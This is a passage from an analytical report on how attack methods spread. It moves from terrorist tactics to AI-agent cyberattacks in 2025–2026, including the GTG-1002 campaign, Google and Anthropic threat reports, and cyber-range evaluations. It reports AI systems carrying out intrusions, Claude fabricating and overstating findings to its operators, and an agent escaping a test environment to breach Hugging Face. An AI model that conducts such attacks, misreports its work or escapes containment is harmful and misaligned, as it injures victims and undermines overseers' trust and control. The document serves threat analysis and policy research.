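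### Why new methods spread slowly

Copying a method can be difficult even for a group with money and experience. In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, Horowitz studied how suicide attacks spread after Hezbollah, a Lebanese group, began using them in 1982. Before al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa in 1998, it sent people to learn from Hezbollah, despite the groups' religious differences. Hezbollah probably also trained members of the Palestinian group Hamas in the early 1990s.

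Suicide attacks made up 3 per cent of terrorist attacks between 1980 and 2001 but caused almost 48 per cent of the deaths, according to a count by the political scientist Robert Pape that Horowitz cites. Moghadam reports in *Motives for Martyrdom* that Iraq had more suicide bombings after the 2003 invasion than all other countries had in the 25 years before the invasion. Nearly all of those attackers used a method that others had introduced decades earlier.

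Most groups never adopted suicide attacks. Horowitz argues that older groups find it harder to change, because their members have built careers on existing tactics and more people can block a new one. FPRI's *The History and Future of Suicide Terrorism* (2008) compares the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA to successful companies stuck in their routines. Of the three, only the PLO adopted suicide attacks, through its Fatah faction, almost two decades after their introduction.

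In a statistical analysis of 233 groups, Horowitz estimates that a religious group has a 50 to 60 per cent chance of adopting the method in its first five years, falling to 27 per cent by year 15. But he measured every group's age in 2006, not when it decided whether to adopt the method. Hezbollah therefore counts as 24 years old, although it adopted the method in its first year. The result could mean that groups founded recently, when the method was already well known, were more likely to use it.

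Gilli and Gilli, in *The spread of military innovations*, also criticise the research design. Once they correct the design, they find that the case no longer supports Horowitz's theory. They put more weight on the tactical advantages of suicide attacks against enemies with better technology. In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, they argue that a group's size is a better measure of its flexibility than its age. The examples of groups that learned from each other do not depend on this dispute.

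Kenney's final report for the Justice Department found that the militants he studied had little capacity to develop new tactics and pass them on. Secrecy kept novices away from experienced members, and the people who planned an attack often carried it out themselves. By contrast, *Terrorist Innovations in Weapons of Mass Effect*, a workshop report, calls innovation a constant feature of terrorism but says little is known about how it happens. Both could be right if a few groups innovate often and most do not.

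### Adapting without much invention

A large insurgency can adapt quickly even if its members rarely invent anything. If each attempt to get round a new countermeasure has a 1 per cent chance of revealing a way to do it, a cell that makes one attempt a week will need 100 weeks on average. With 50 such cells, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given week is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 per cent, so the average wait for the first success is about two and a half weeks. The other cells can then copy the successful method.

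These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that cells survive their failures and share what they learn. Kenney's and Horowitz's work suggests that sharing can be slow. But the example shows why how fast a whole insurgency adapts is a poor guide to how inventive its members are.

| Step | Who does it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Developing a new tactic | A few groups or specialists | Invention |
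| Learning it | Other groups, from trainers or by observation | Copied |
| Making the bombs | Practised bomb makers | Mostly copied, but dependent on skill |
| Fitting an attack to local conditions | Local fighters | Adjusted |
| Responding to a countermeasure | Whoever finds an answer first, then others | Invention or adjusted, then copied |

These labels are less certain than those for the Irish ransomware attack, where investigators could reconstruct individual steps. Responses to countermeasures count here as invention or adjustment because insurgents could usually develop them between attacks. There is little evidence of what insurgents did when something went wrong during an attack.

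Johnson and colleagues emphasise adaptation. So do Jackson, Baker and colleagues (2005), who studied how terrorist groups learn and how governments could use that knowledge in *Aptitude for Destruction Volume I*. Clauset and Gleditsch emphasise numbers and repetition. Kenney and Horowitz fall between these positions, because both think that people often need direct contact with someone experienced before they can repeat a method.

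The fall in attacks in Iraq suggests that insurgents do not always catch up. They had years of practice, many people and a strong reason to adapt, but the gaps between fatal days still grew. Nothing they copied or invented after the surge restored their earlier pace.

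## Computer break-ins carried out largely by AI, 2025 and 2026

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. Unlike a worm, it can choose its next action based on the result of its last one. Since 2025, Anthropic, Google and others have reported break-ins carried out mostly by agents.

These reports are the most direct evidence of how AI systems handle surprises during an attack. They are hard to check because they contain few step-by-step records and most come from companies that make the AI or sell protection against attackers.

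### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its model Claude to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins.

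The hackers had built software that directed many copies of Claude at once. After an operator entered a target, the software divided the attack into small technical tasks, assigned them to the copies, tracked the results and moved on to the next stage. It also kept records so that a campaign could resume after a break. Most of the tools were open-source programs that security professionals use to test networks, and the hackers' own code mainly connected these tools to Claude.

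Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It gives two examples of how long Claude and the operator spent on a task.

| Task | Claude | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and getting in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Copying a database and sorting its contents | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

If the operator's shortest times went with the AI's shortest times, and the longest with the longest, the operator did 3 to 5 per cent of the work in these examples, measured by time. Anthropic estimates people's share of the total effort at 10 to 20 per cent, perhaps because its figure includes choosing targets and setting up each campaign.

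The operators still made the main decisions. They chose which organisations to attack, and approved both the move from looking for flaws to exploiting them and the use of stolen passwords to get further into a network. They also decided which data to take.

| Step | Who did it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Building the framework | The hackers | Invention, using existing tools |
| Choosing the organisations | The hackers | Unknown |
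| Mapping each network | Claude | Copied |
| Finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it | Claude, with approval before use | Adjusted |
| Finding out what stolen passwords opened | Claude, with approval | Adjusted |
| Choosing data to steal | Claude, with final approval | Adjusted |
| Keeping records of the attack | Claude | Copied |

Some of the "adjusted" steps may have involved improvisation. Claude worked out on its own which passwords gave access to which systems, and the framework changed its later requests based on what Claude found. But Anthropic does not describe any case where the usual methods failed and Claude found another way. Every network is different, so a professional tester who explores a new one with familiar tools is adjusting rather than improvising.

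Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Even an agent that is good at solving problems will not look for another way if it records a failed step as a success.

The hackers could fail often and still break in somewhere because they attacked so many organisations. If each attempt has a one-in-six chance of success, a group with one target will probably fail, but a group with 30 will almost certainly get into at least one (1 − (5/6)^30, or 99.6 per cent). Claude made it easier to attack many targets by saving the operators time. If each four-hour task needs ten minutes of an operator's attention, one operator can in principle supervise 24 tasks at once.

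### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Anthropic's report names no victims and includes no logs or technical traces that other security companies could look for in their own records. The company told the affected organisations and the authorities about the attacks, but other readers have to trust its account.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, are wary of such case studies. They say that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend, and that AI companies generally do not publish the data behind their reports. They also cite a rebuttal by the journalist Dan Goodin, who reported that researchers questioned whether the attack was 90 per cent autonomous. Goodin pointed to a high failure rate, and his rebuttal reflected a wider doubt that AI was making attackers much more effective.

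The objection about autonomy is partly about what the percentage measures. Anthropic says it inferred the figure from the speed, number and pattern of requests, but does not explain the calculation. If a person makes a dozen decisions while an agent carries out thousands of actions, the person's share of the actions is tiny, but those decisions may have determined whether the attack succeeded. We can't tell whether the operators' approval was a formality without knowing how often they rejected Claude's proposals.

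The failure rate is less damaging to Anthropic's account. Most of the 30 or so attacks apparently failed, but nobody knows how many would have succeeded if the same people had worked without AI. Anthropic's motives are also mixed. An alarming report advertises how capable its model is, but it shows that the company failed to prevent serious misuse, and the passage about invented results makes the model look less capable. The broad account seems credible, particularly since Google has reported similar attacks, but the figure of 80 to 90 per cent deserves less confidence.

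### What 832 banned accounts used AI for

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader view of how attackers use AI than a single campaign can. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers, who work for Anthropic, chose accounts with enough detail to match the activity to ATT&CK, the public catalogue of attackers' techniques, which gave them 13,873 observations.

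| Purpose | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware or other capabilities | 69% |
| Disguising files or information | 65% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 56% |
| Weakening defences | 55% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Lateral movement means going from the first compromised computer to others on the same network. The attacker of Ireland's health service reached the hospitals this way. Lateral movement depends heavily on how each network is set up. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers were much less likely to use AI for decisions inside a network than for preparation.

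But the 6.5 per cent is a share of all the accounts, including those of people who never got into a network. If, hypothetically, only 100 of the 832 had got into one, the 54 who used AI for lateral movement would be more than half of them. Anthropic may also have banned some people before they reached this stage. The figure therefore shows that AI-directed lateral movement was uncommon in this group, but it does not show that AI was bad at it or that successful intruders chose not to use it.

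Observations of attackers using AI to look for accounts on a network rose by 8.9 per cent between the first and second halves of the year, while observations of them using it to develop malware and other capabilities fell by 12 per cent. Anthropic also gave each attacker's account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker, the AI's contribution and the actual or possible harm. The share with at least a medium score rose from 33 to 56 per cent during the year, although the researchers say better detection may explain some of this.

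People who used AI for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for everyone. This may be partly circular, because the researchers say lateral movement is one of the activities they weighted most heavily. Their finding about skill is more informative. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so skilled attackers were only slightly more likely than others to get dangerous help from AI.

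The number of techniques was no better as a guide to risk. GTG-1002 had the maximum score of 100 but used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. The median was 16. Guru and colleagues think GTG-1002 stood out because its framework linked the techniques, so that Claude could go from one stage to the next without waiting for a person to type each command.

### What a list of techniques leaves out

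Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches suggests that attackers mostly use AI for techniques that are already well known. For each technique, Verizon counted the known malicious programs in MITRE's catalogue that already used it. The median technique had 55, according to a summary of the report on a personal blog, jcmunera.pages.dev. Fewer than 2.5 per cent of the observations involved a technique with at most one such program. CGTN (2026) reports that Verizon called AI's main impact "currently operational", meaning that attackers were using it to automate and scale up existing techniques.

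Verizon's count of 793 attackers and Guru and colleagues' count of 832 accounts need not conflict. Both came from Anthropic's records, but Anthropic gave Verizon 11 months of data and added a twelfth for its own study. That month would account for the 39 extra accounts. The earlier average was 72 a month, but the number could easily vary that much. Since the two reports largely describe the same people, neither independently confirms the other.

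The figure of 55 is good evidence that attackers mostly asked for help with familiar kinds of work. It is weaker evidence of how much of that work was copied, because the categories in ATT&CK are broad. In ATT&CK, breaking into a server through a previously unknown flaw counts as the same technique as breaking in with a ten-year-old exploit, so a new method can appear in the data as a common one.

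ATT&CK also has no entries for some of what AI agents do, according to Guru and colleagues, such as directing a whole attack, deciding during the attack where to go next, or carrying out those decisions without a person. All 13,873 observations fitted existing categories, but the behaviour that distinguished the most dangerous attackers had no category. The researchers are discussing with MITRE how to add such behaviour.

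Classifying an attack by its ATT&CK techniques can miss improvisation. Suppose an agent finds that a stolen password no longer works, searches the files it can reach, and finds another. The ATT&CK record would list two common techniques, but not that the agent tried the second because the first had failed, or whether it had instructions for that situation.

Rare techniques may also matter out of proportion to their number. 2.5 per cent of 13,873 observations would be about 350, and a single exploit, EternalBlue, helped two worms do billions of dollars of damage. Verizon notes that the data predate the latest advances in AI.

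### What hackers say on open forums

Hughes and colleagues studied people who may never have had an Anthropic account, using a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They searched it for AI-related words and found 97,895 discussions that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. They read about 3,200 of these closely, and later added a sample of 575 discussions to cover developments up to July 2026.

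The researchers found little sign that AI had made cybercrime easier for beginners, who got more use from ready-made scripts than from AI. People who could already program saved time, mostly on ordinary coding not specific to crime. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new vulnerability. In 2026 many forum members adopted Claude for programming, but newcomers complained that they still needed expertise to get anything useful from it.

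AI made more difference where criminals already relied on automation, for example in running fake social media accounts and filling websites with text to attract advertising money. Even there, people had to do a lot of editing and management.

One reason AI had only a small effect on beginners may be that they needed little skill in the first place. Someone who can buy a working exploit or download a tested script gains little from a program that helps write one.

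Hughes and colleagues also argue that most new kinds of attack come from universities, security companies and government agencies, because the criminal underground lacks the research money, skills and organisation to develop them. Criminals are better at adapting other people's technology and finding ways to make money from it. This fits Collier and Clayton's account of ransomware.

But a lack of inventors among criminals offers little protection if other people publish what they invent, because criminals can adopt it quickly. Anyone can download PentAGI, an open-source framework in which AI agents test a network's security by attacking it. Several of the groups that Anthropic investigated in 2026 used such frameworks, less than a year after GTG-1002 had built its own.

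The researchers also think that if agents were transforming cybercrime, somebody would be selling them or writing guides to them on the forums. This argument is weaker for agents than it was for earlier tools, because there is little to sell when people can get agents from ordinary companies or download them free. When forum members asked for bots to carry out certain tasks, others generally told them to use mainstream companies' agents.

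The forums are also open to anyone, so they reveal little about important attackers such as private groups, large criminal organisations and governments. They are good evidence about beginners, who ask for help in public, but much weaker evidence about people with a reason to keep a successful method secret.

### The break-ins Anthropic reported in September 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report, which also describes the network of AI dating personas, covers several groups that used Claude for hacking between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of these operations, AI directed the attack or carried out parts of it. Like the dating network, these cases are notable rather than typical.

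The clearest examples of AI adjusting to unfamiliar systems involve people whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. They often gave Claude a general goal, such as finding out what a stolen password could open. Claude then examined the system, wrote and ran programs, summarised the results and repeated this until it had finished. The suspects may often not have understood the systems they were stealing from. In one case they went from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of a theft that affected more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

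This goes further than following a playbook, because nobody had written instructions for each company's system. An agent that reads a cloud service's public documentation and applies a known method is adjusting rather than improvising. Whether Claude also improvised depends on what went wrong during the attacks. Anthropic says AI made unusual and obscure set-ups easy to understand and exploit, but it mostly reports the outcomes, not the obstacles Claude met or how it dealt with them.

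Another group broke into one AI company, then attacked about 30 others in four days by the same route, with slight changes for each. Its stated goal was to get access to a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen ways to get that access, and all of them failed.

Two other cases involved invention. A Chinese-speaking group had AI agents search for flaws in security products around the clock, and one part of this project produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. A French-speaking activist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, which many websites run on, and got into at least four sites with it. The activist also wrote a backdoor on the spot after finding a flaw that made it possible, which was about as improvised as any step in the report. At least 14 of the 42 organisations on the activist's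 list suffered a break-in.

Anthropic nevertheless says that no operation depended on an entirely novel technique. The disagreement is largely about definitions. The attackers found new flaws, but of kinds that defenders already knew about. This report counts the first exploit for an unknown flaw as an invention, even if the flaw is of a familiar type.

### Less skill or fewer people

Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, but some of its own examples fit the finding by Hughes and colleagues that AI mainly helped people with existing skills. Two members of the Chinese-speaking group were undergraduates studying computer and communication engineering, and one had interned at a security company. The French-speaking activist built a custom scanning program and a search engine for stolen data. Claude may have done much of the programming, but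 the activist still needed skill to know what to ask for.

The cases are better evidence that AI reduces the number of people an attack requires. One activist handled dozens of targets, and small groups ran several lines of work at once. At Conti, paid testers rechecked the malware after each antivirus update. A Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report had AI agents do this testing and rework any program that security products had begun to recognise.

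People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step, so more AI autonomy did not always mean more harm.

These attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the best AI available. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its more capable Fable and Mythos models. The cases are therefore a poor guide to how well the strongest current models would deal with an obstacle.

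### Attacks without an operator

Google has reported attacks in which people did even less. In one, a suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a group of AI agents there, which stole thousands of credentials in under six hours. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, the agents followed prepared playbooks to search for credentials but did their own troubleshooting, for which a Conti affiliate would have had to ask a colleague. It would help to know what the problems were, since restarting a crashed program takes much less ingenuity than finding a way round a defence.

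*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) covers an attack described in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November. Google believes it was the first attack in which AI ran every stage of the break-in without a person. The system compared widely used software before and after each security update, worked out which flaw the update had fixed, wrote an exploit and used it. Data on the attackers' server suggested that they were targeting French media, entertainment and education websites.

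The AI in this attack did the work that mass attackers used to buy from specialists. If exploits become this cheap, the work-averse model predicts that attackers will move on to new flaws sooner. The quality of the exploits may still limit attackers. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written many of them.

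Full automation does not show that the system could improvise, because a system that attacks many websites can abandon those where its exploit fails, as human mass attackers do. Otto gives no figures for victims or losses, so the amount of harm the system did is also unclear.

Google's counts of zero-days are consistent with faster discovery of new flaws. Attackers exploited 22 in August 2026, compared with a monthly rate of 11 earlier in the year and an average of eight a month in 2025. But August is only one month, and the counts do not separate flaws found by AI from those found by people.

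In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a security test by OpenAI. Hugging Face said an autonomous agent had driven the attack "end-to-end" (Moyo, 2026, *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack*). The agent reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign that it had tampered with public models. Hughes and colleagues cite the incident as a case of a model escaping its developer's closed test environment.

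The test's designers presumably had not planned for this, so the agent seems to have improvised more than it would in an attack where the operators supplied the goal and the tools. It may still have used well-known methods at each step.

### Counting the reported attacks

Switzerland has confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). This success rate is much higher than GTG-1002's, but five cases are very few, and the authorities may be less likely to hear of failed attacks.

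A larger count comes from *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online database of published reports.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 17 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported attacks involving AI | 5 | 27 | 80 | 177 |
| Attacks that AI partly or wholly carried out | 0 | 0 | 13 | 79 |

The share of reported attacks in which AI did more than assist a person rose from 16 per cent in 2025 to 45 per cent in 2026. The database classes 25 attacks as run by AI on its own, although Google described its November case as the first with no person involved at any stage. The two presumably use different criteria.

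The increase is large, but some of it may come from growing interest in the subject, because the database counts what people publish. It also includes frauds with fake voices and videos, in which nobody broke into a computer. Only 57 of the 289 entries have two or more independent publishers, so most depend on a single organisation's account.

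## Whether the human record applies to AI systems

Mass attackers, Conti's affiliates and the workers in scam compounds did a great deal of harm with methods that other people had worked out. An AI system that copes badly with the unexpected might therefore do comparable harm. This inference assumes that the system could do what those people did without the other abilities they had. A ransomware affiliate following a manual could also read an error message, notice that a command had done nothing, or ask a colleague. The record of what offenders did is a poor guide to which of their abilities they needed.

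### Two views of how much an AI attacker needs

Martin Zugec, who works for the security company Bitdefender, argues fully for the inference in an article for The Hacker News. He thinks language models are poor at the unusual ideas that new exploits require. Every AI attack his company had analysed was technically worse than an average human attacker's. He still expects such attacks to be dangerous, because thousands of companies use the same cloud services with the same default settings, so a method that works on one will work on many. Human hackers have limited time and choose the victims who pay most, but if an attack costs $5, even a $500 ransom is worth collecting.

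In Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier draws a similar conclusion from the history of "script kiddies", people who used other people's hacking tools without understanding them. As the tools spread, more people with little skill became potential attackers. Schneier now thinks that most AI models can carry out attacks with little direction. In 2025, he had said in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* that the results of telling an AI to break into a network "aren't great".

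The same article quotes John Halstead of the Centre for Governance of AI, who thinks an AI would need to be much more capable than that. He says a cyberattack involves very diverse tasks and a lot of independent action in new environments. He thinks an AI that could get into the most secure systems would be very close to AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do more or less anything people can).

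Zugec and Halstead disagree less than they seem to, because Zugec writes about small companies with poor security and Halstead writes about critical infrastructure. Halstead also questions how great the harm has been, pointing out that even NotPetya did only about $10 billion of damage and that very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions. The record of routine attacks is therefore evidence about harm on that scale, but not about much larger harm.

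Events in autumn 2026 fit Zugec's view. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September. The attackers used software that directs AI agents, and the agency said none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. It thought good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. But it did not estimate the damage, and people were still running the software.

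Writers on AI takeover have made a related argument. King (2023), in *The way AGI wins could look very stupid*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that an AI might defeat humanity with plans that look absurd, just as early chess computers won with ugly moves. This supports the inference less than the title suggests, because King assumes that the AI could tell which of many odd plans would work, which would take better judgement than people have. A commenter on the post replies that the chess computers' ugly moves came from their limitations, and that they won because they could calculate further than people. Similarly, Nintil's essay *Set Sail For Fail?* argues that AGI could be dangerous without new science, superhuman manipulation or rapid self-improvement. But a system with general intelligence would presumably be good at handling surprises.

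### Repairs that no manual records

People who follow a routine constantly make small corrections. They retype a password they got wrong, skip a step that somebody has already done, or find a button that has moved since the instructions were written. Nobody records these corrections, so the tables above count a step full of them as "copied". Kenney's distinction between written knowledge and practical skill is partly about these corrections.

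An AI system might fail at these repairs even if it knew the whole method. In a hypothetical attack with 40 steps and five small problems at each step, the attacker would have to deal with all 200 problems.

| Share of snags the attacker can deal with | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| 95% | About 1 in 28,500 |
| 99% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 98% |

An AI that dealt with 99 per cent of the snags would look reliable on any single step but fail at the whole task about six times out of seven. Most people fix such snags so easily that they hardly notice doing it, so a study of human offenders would not reveal the problem.

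In early 2026 this was a serious objection to the inference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, found that AI agents could not reliably carry out long attacks. They ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done, and failed to recover from simple errors without human help. The review found no real attack that an AI had carried out from start to finish, though Google reported such an attack nine months later.

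### Where AI agents get stuck

The best evidence since then comes from cyber ranges, simulated networks where researchers can watch an AI agent carry out an attack. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built one called The Last Ones. Its 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute later built a much harder range, Zero Energy.

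| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

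*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) gives the figure for Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The figure casts doubt on Schneier's claim that smaller open models are as good as the best ones.

The first version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. If every step had been equally hard, a model that finished three attempts in ten would have averaged about 18. Kimi K3 averaged 17, compared with 12 under the same assumption. Both models therefore failed later than they would have if small problems had stopped them at a constant rate, which suggests that a few hard steps caused most of the failures. Ten attempts is a small sample, though, and some of Mythos Preview's attempts may have ended only because they reached the institute's limit on how much text the model could process, since its results were still improving at that limit.

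The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, and that it easily does others that people find hard. A third range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer network. The same article reports that the newer version finished the range in three of ten attempts.

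Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* contains a clearer example. Irregular, a company that tests AI models, gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware, grouped by expected difficulty. The model solved 63 per cent of the easy ones, 30 per cent of the medium ones, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14, 15 and 17 per cent of the first three groups, so it did slightly better as the expected difficulty rose. If experts can't predict which challenges an AI will fail, a list of the steps that human offenders found routine isn't a very good guide either.

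Zero Energy is the best test so far of whether agents can deal with an unfamiliar network. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy, unlike The Last Ones, has no planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168.

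This greatly weakens the objection about small repairs, at least for the leading models. It also weakens Halstead's point about new environments. The AI Security Institute got a similar result on one of its own systems, which was not built as a test. For under £150, a model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other people's data by combining five separate steps. The institute says its engineers could follow the route but found it unintuitive, and that a routine review would probably have missed it.

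Zero Energy was in some ways easier to attack than a well-defended company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network had automatic defences, but no security team was watching it. Some real victims also fail to respond to an attack. Ireland's health service, for example, received repeated warnings in 2021 and stopped nothing. We can therefore learn something from a range without defenders about victims like the health service, but much less about ones like Beaumont Hospital, which responded.

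Irregular's results suggest that AI models are still weak at avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59 per cent of attempts at long scenarios that required it to adapt and recover from failures, up from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that involved evading defences, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 per cent. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets.

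Models may also be worse at exploiting new flaws than old ones. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39 per cent on a version made from flaws of the previous three months. It may have learned about the older flaws in training, in which case it was partly copying. But the newer flaws may have been harder to exploit.

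How well AI handles novelty is a separate question from how much novelty harm requires. AI has quickly become better at handling novelty. ARC Prize, which runs a test of unfamiliar puzzles called ARC-AGI-3, reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Companies sometimes use novelty as a threshold for risk. OpenAI puts a model in its highest category of cyber risk if it can carry out "end-to-end novel strategies" against hardened targets, or develop zero-days for many hardened critical systems without human help, but the attack on Ireland's health service required neither capability.

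### An attack with 40 steps

The example of an eight-step offence can be extended to attacks of any length. Let an attack have n steps, let p be the chance of an obstacle at each step, and let q be the chance that the attacker overcomes it. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is

(1 − p·(1 − q))ⁿ

Suppose an attack has 40 steps, each with a 10 per cent chance of an obstacle, so the attacker meets four obstacles on average. The last column uses Zugec's figure of $5 an attempt.

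| Chance of overcoming an obstacle (q) | Success against one target | Expected successes against 1,000 targets | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 15 | $338 |
| 0.5 | 13% | 129 | $39 |
| 0.9 | 67% | 669 | $7 |

An attacker who can't overcome a single obstacle will almost always fail against one chosen target, but will succeed about 15 times against 1,000 targets. If each victim pays $500, the attacker makes a profit, but only because each attempt costs very little. At $168 an attempt, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, each success would cost about $11,400.

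The model gives every target the same chance of an obstacle at each step, which understates how often a clumsy attacker would succeed. Suppose half of the 1,000 targets have a 2 per cent chance of an obstacle at each step and the other half have an 18 per cent chance. The average is still 10 per cent, but an attacker with q = 0 now succeeds about 223 times, almost always against the easier half. So the variety of real networks, which Halstead sees as a difficulty for AI, helps an attacker who doesn't care which ones it gets into. Scam companies benefit from similar variety among their victims when they drop the doubtful ones and keep the trusting ones.

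An attacker who wants one particular target can only try again. If the attempts were independent, 47 would give an even chance of success at q = 0. *Sovereign by necessity?* gives a cost of about £65 for a full attempt at the 32-step range, so 47 would cost roughly £3,000. But each attempt on one network meets the same obstacles, so an attacker who can't get past them the first time probably won't the next time. Each failure also gives the defenders another chance to notice the attack.

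### When every target has the same obstacle

The figure of 15 successes assumes that each target's obstacles are independent of the others'. A patch that every target installs breaks this assumption. If the attack needs the flaw that the patch fixes, an attacker with q = 0 fails against every target, however many there are.

In the extreme case, all 1,000 targets have identical obstacles and the attacker always does the same thing. The attacker then has a 1.5 per cent chance of 1,000 successes and a 98.5 per cent chance of none. The average is still about 15, but almost all the expected harm now comes from one rare disaster. Zugec fears something similar when he warns of a second WannaCry. But a shared obstacle can also help defenders, as Hutchins's web address did against the original WannaCry.

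Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) quotes Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, as saying that major technology companies fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. But a patch is a shared obstacle only if people install it, and organisations have been slow to do so. An attacker who can't get past a patch would therefore still have many unpatched targets.

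AI agents might be more prone to shared failures than people are, because copies of one model have the same knowledge and blind spots, while human hackers have learned different things. But chance also makes a considerable difference to what each copy does. The newer version of Mythos Preview attacked the same simulated network ten times and succeeded six times.

Copies of an AI agent could also share their successes much faster than insurgent groups, which sometimes took years to adopt a method. If one copy finds a way round a new defence, its operator can give the solution to all the others within minutes. A defence that stops 999 copies out of 1,000 might therefore work only until the last one gets past it.

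### Cheap attempts and tailored attacks

Human criminals usually have to choose between attacking many people the same way and studying one victim closely. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue that language models could remove this choice. Their argument, like the work-averse model, is based on comparing what an attack earns with the upfront cost of an exploit. They use this comparison to explain why criminals target popular software and treat every victim alike.

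Carlini and colleagues point out that a program with 10,000 users is easier to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier. Suppose an exploit for the popular program costs $500,000, one for the obscure program costs $20,000, and each user is worth $1. The first earns $9.5 million and the second loses $10,000. If AI cut the cost of the second exploit to $2,000, it would earn $8,000, and there are many obscure programs. (These numbers are invented.)

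AI could also increase the profit per victim. Ransomware attackers demand the same from everyone because they don't have time to read each victim's files and work out what that person would pay most to protect. Carlini and colleagues tested whether a model could do this reading, using half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, a collapsed American energy company. The model found over 600 passwords, and more than 95 per cent of what it flagged was correct. An ordinary scanning tool found just over 300, with just under 70 per cent correct. Without human help, the model also found an executive's affair, which a criminal could use for blackmail.

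The tool cost $1.50 to run, and the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100, or at most 67 cents per employee. Carlini and colleagues thought some of their attacks were still too expensive for wide use in 2025, but expected prices to fall. The Enron test also covers only what happens after a break-in, so it doesn't show that a model could get into 150 people's computers.

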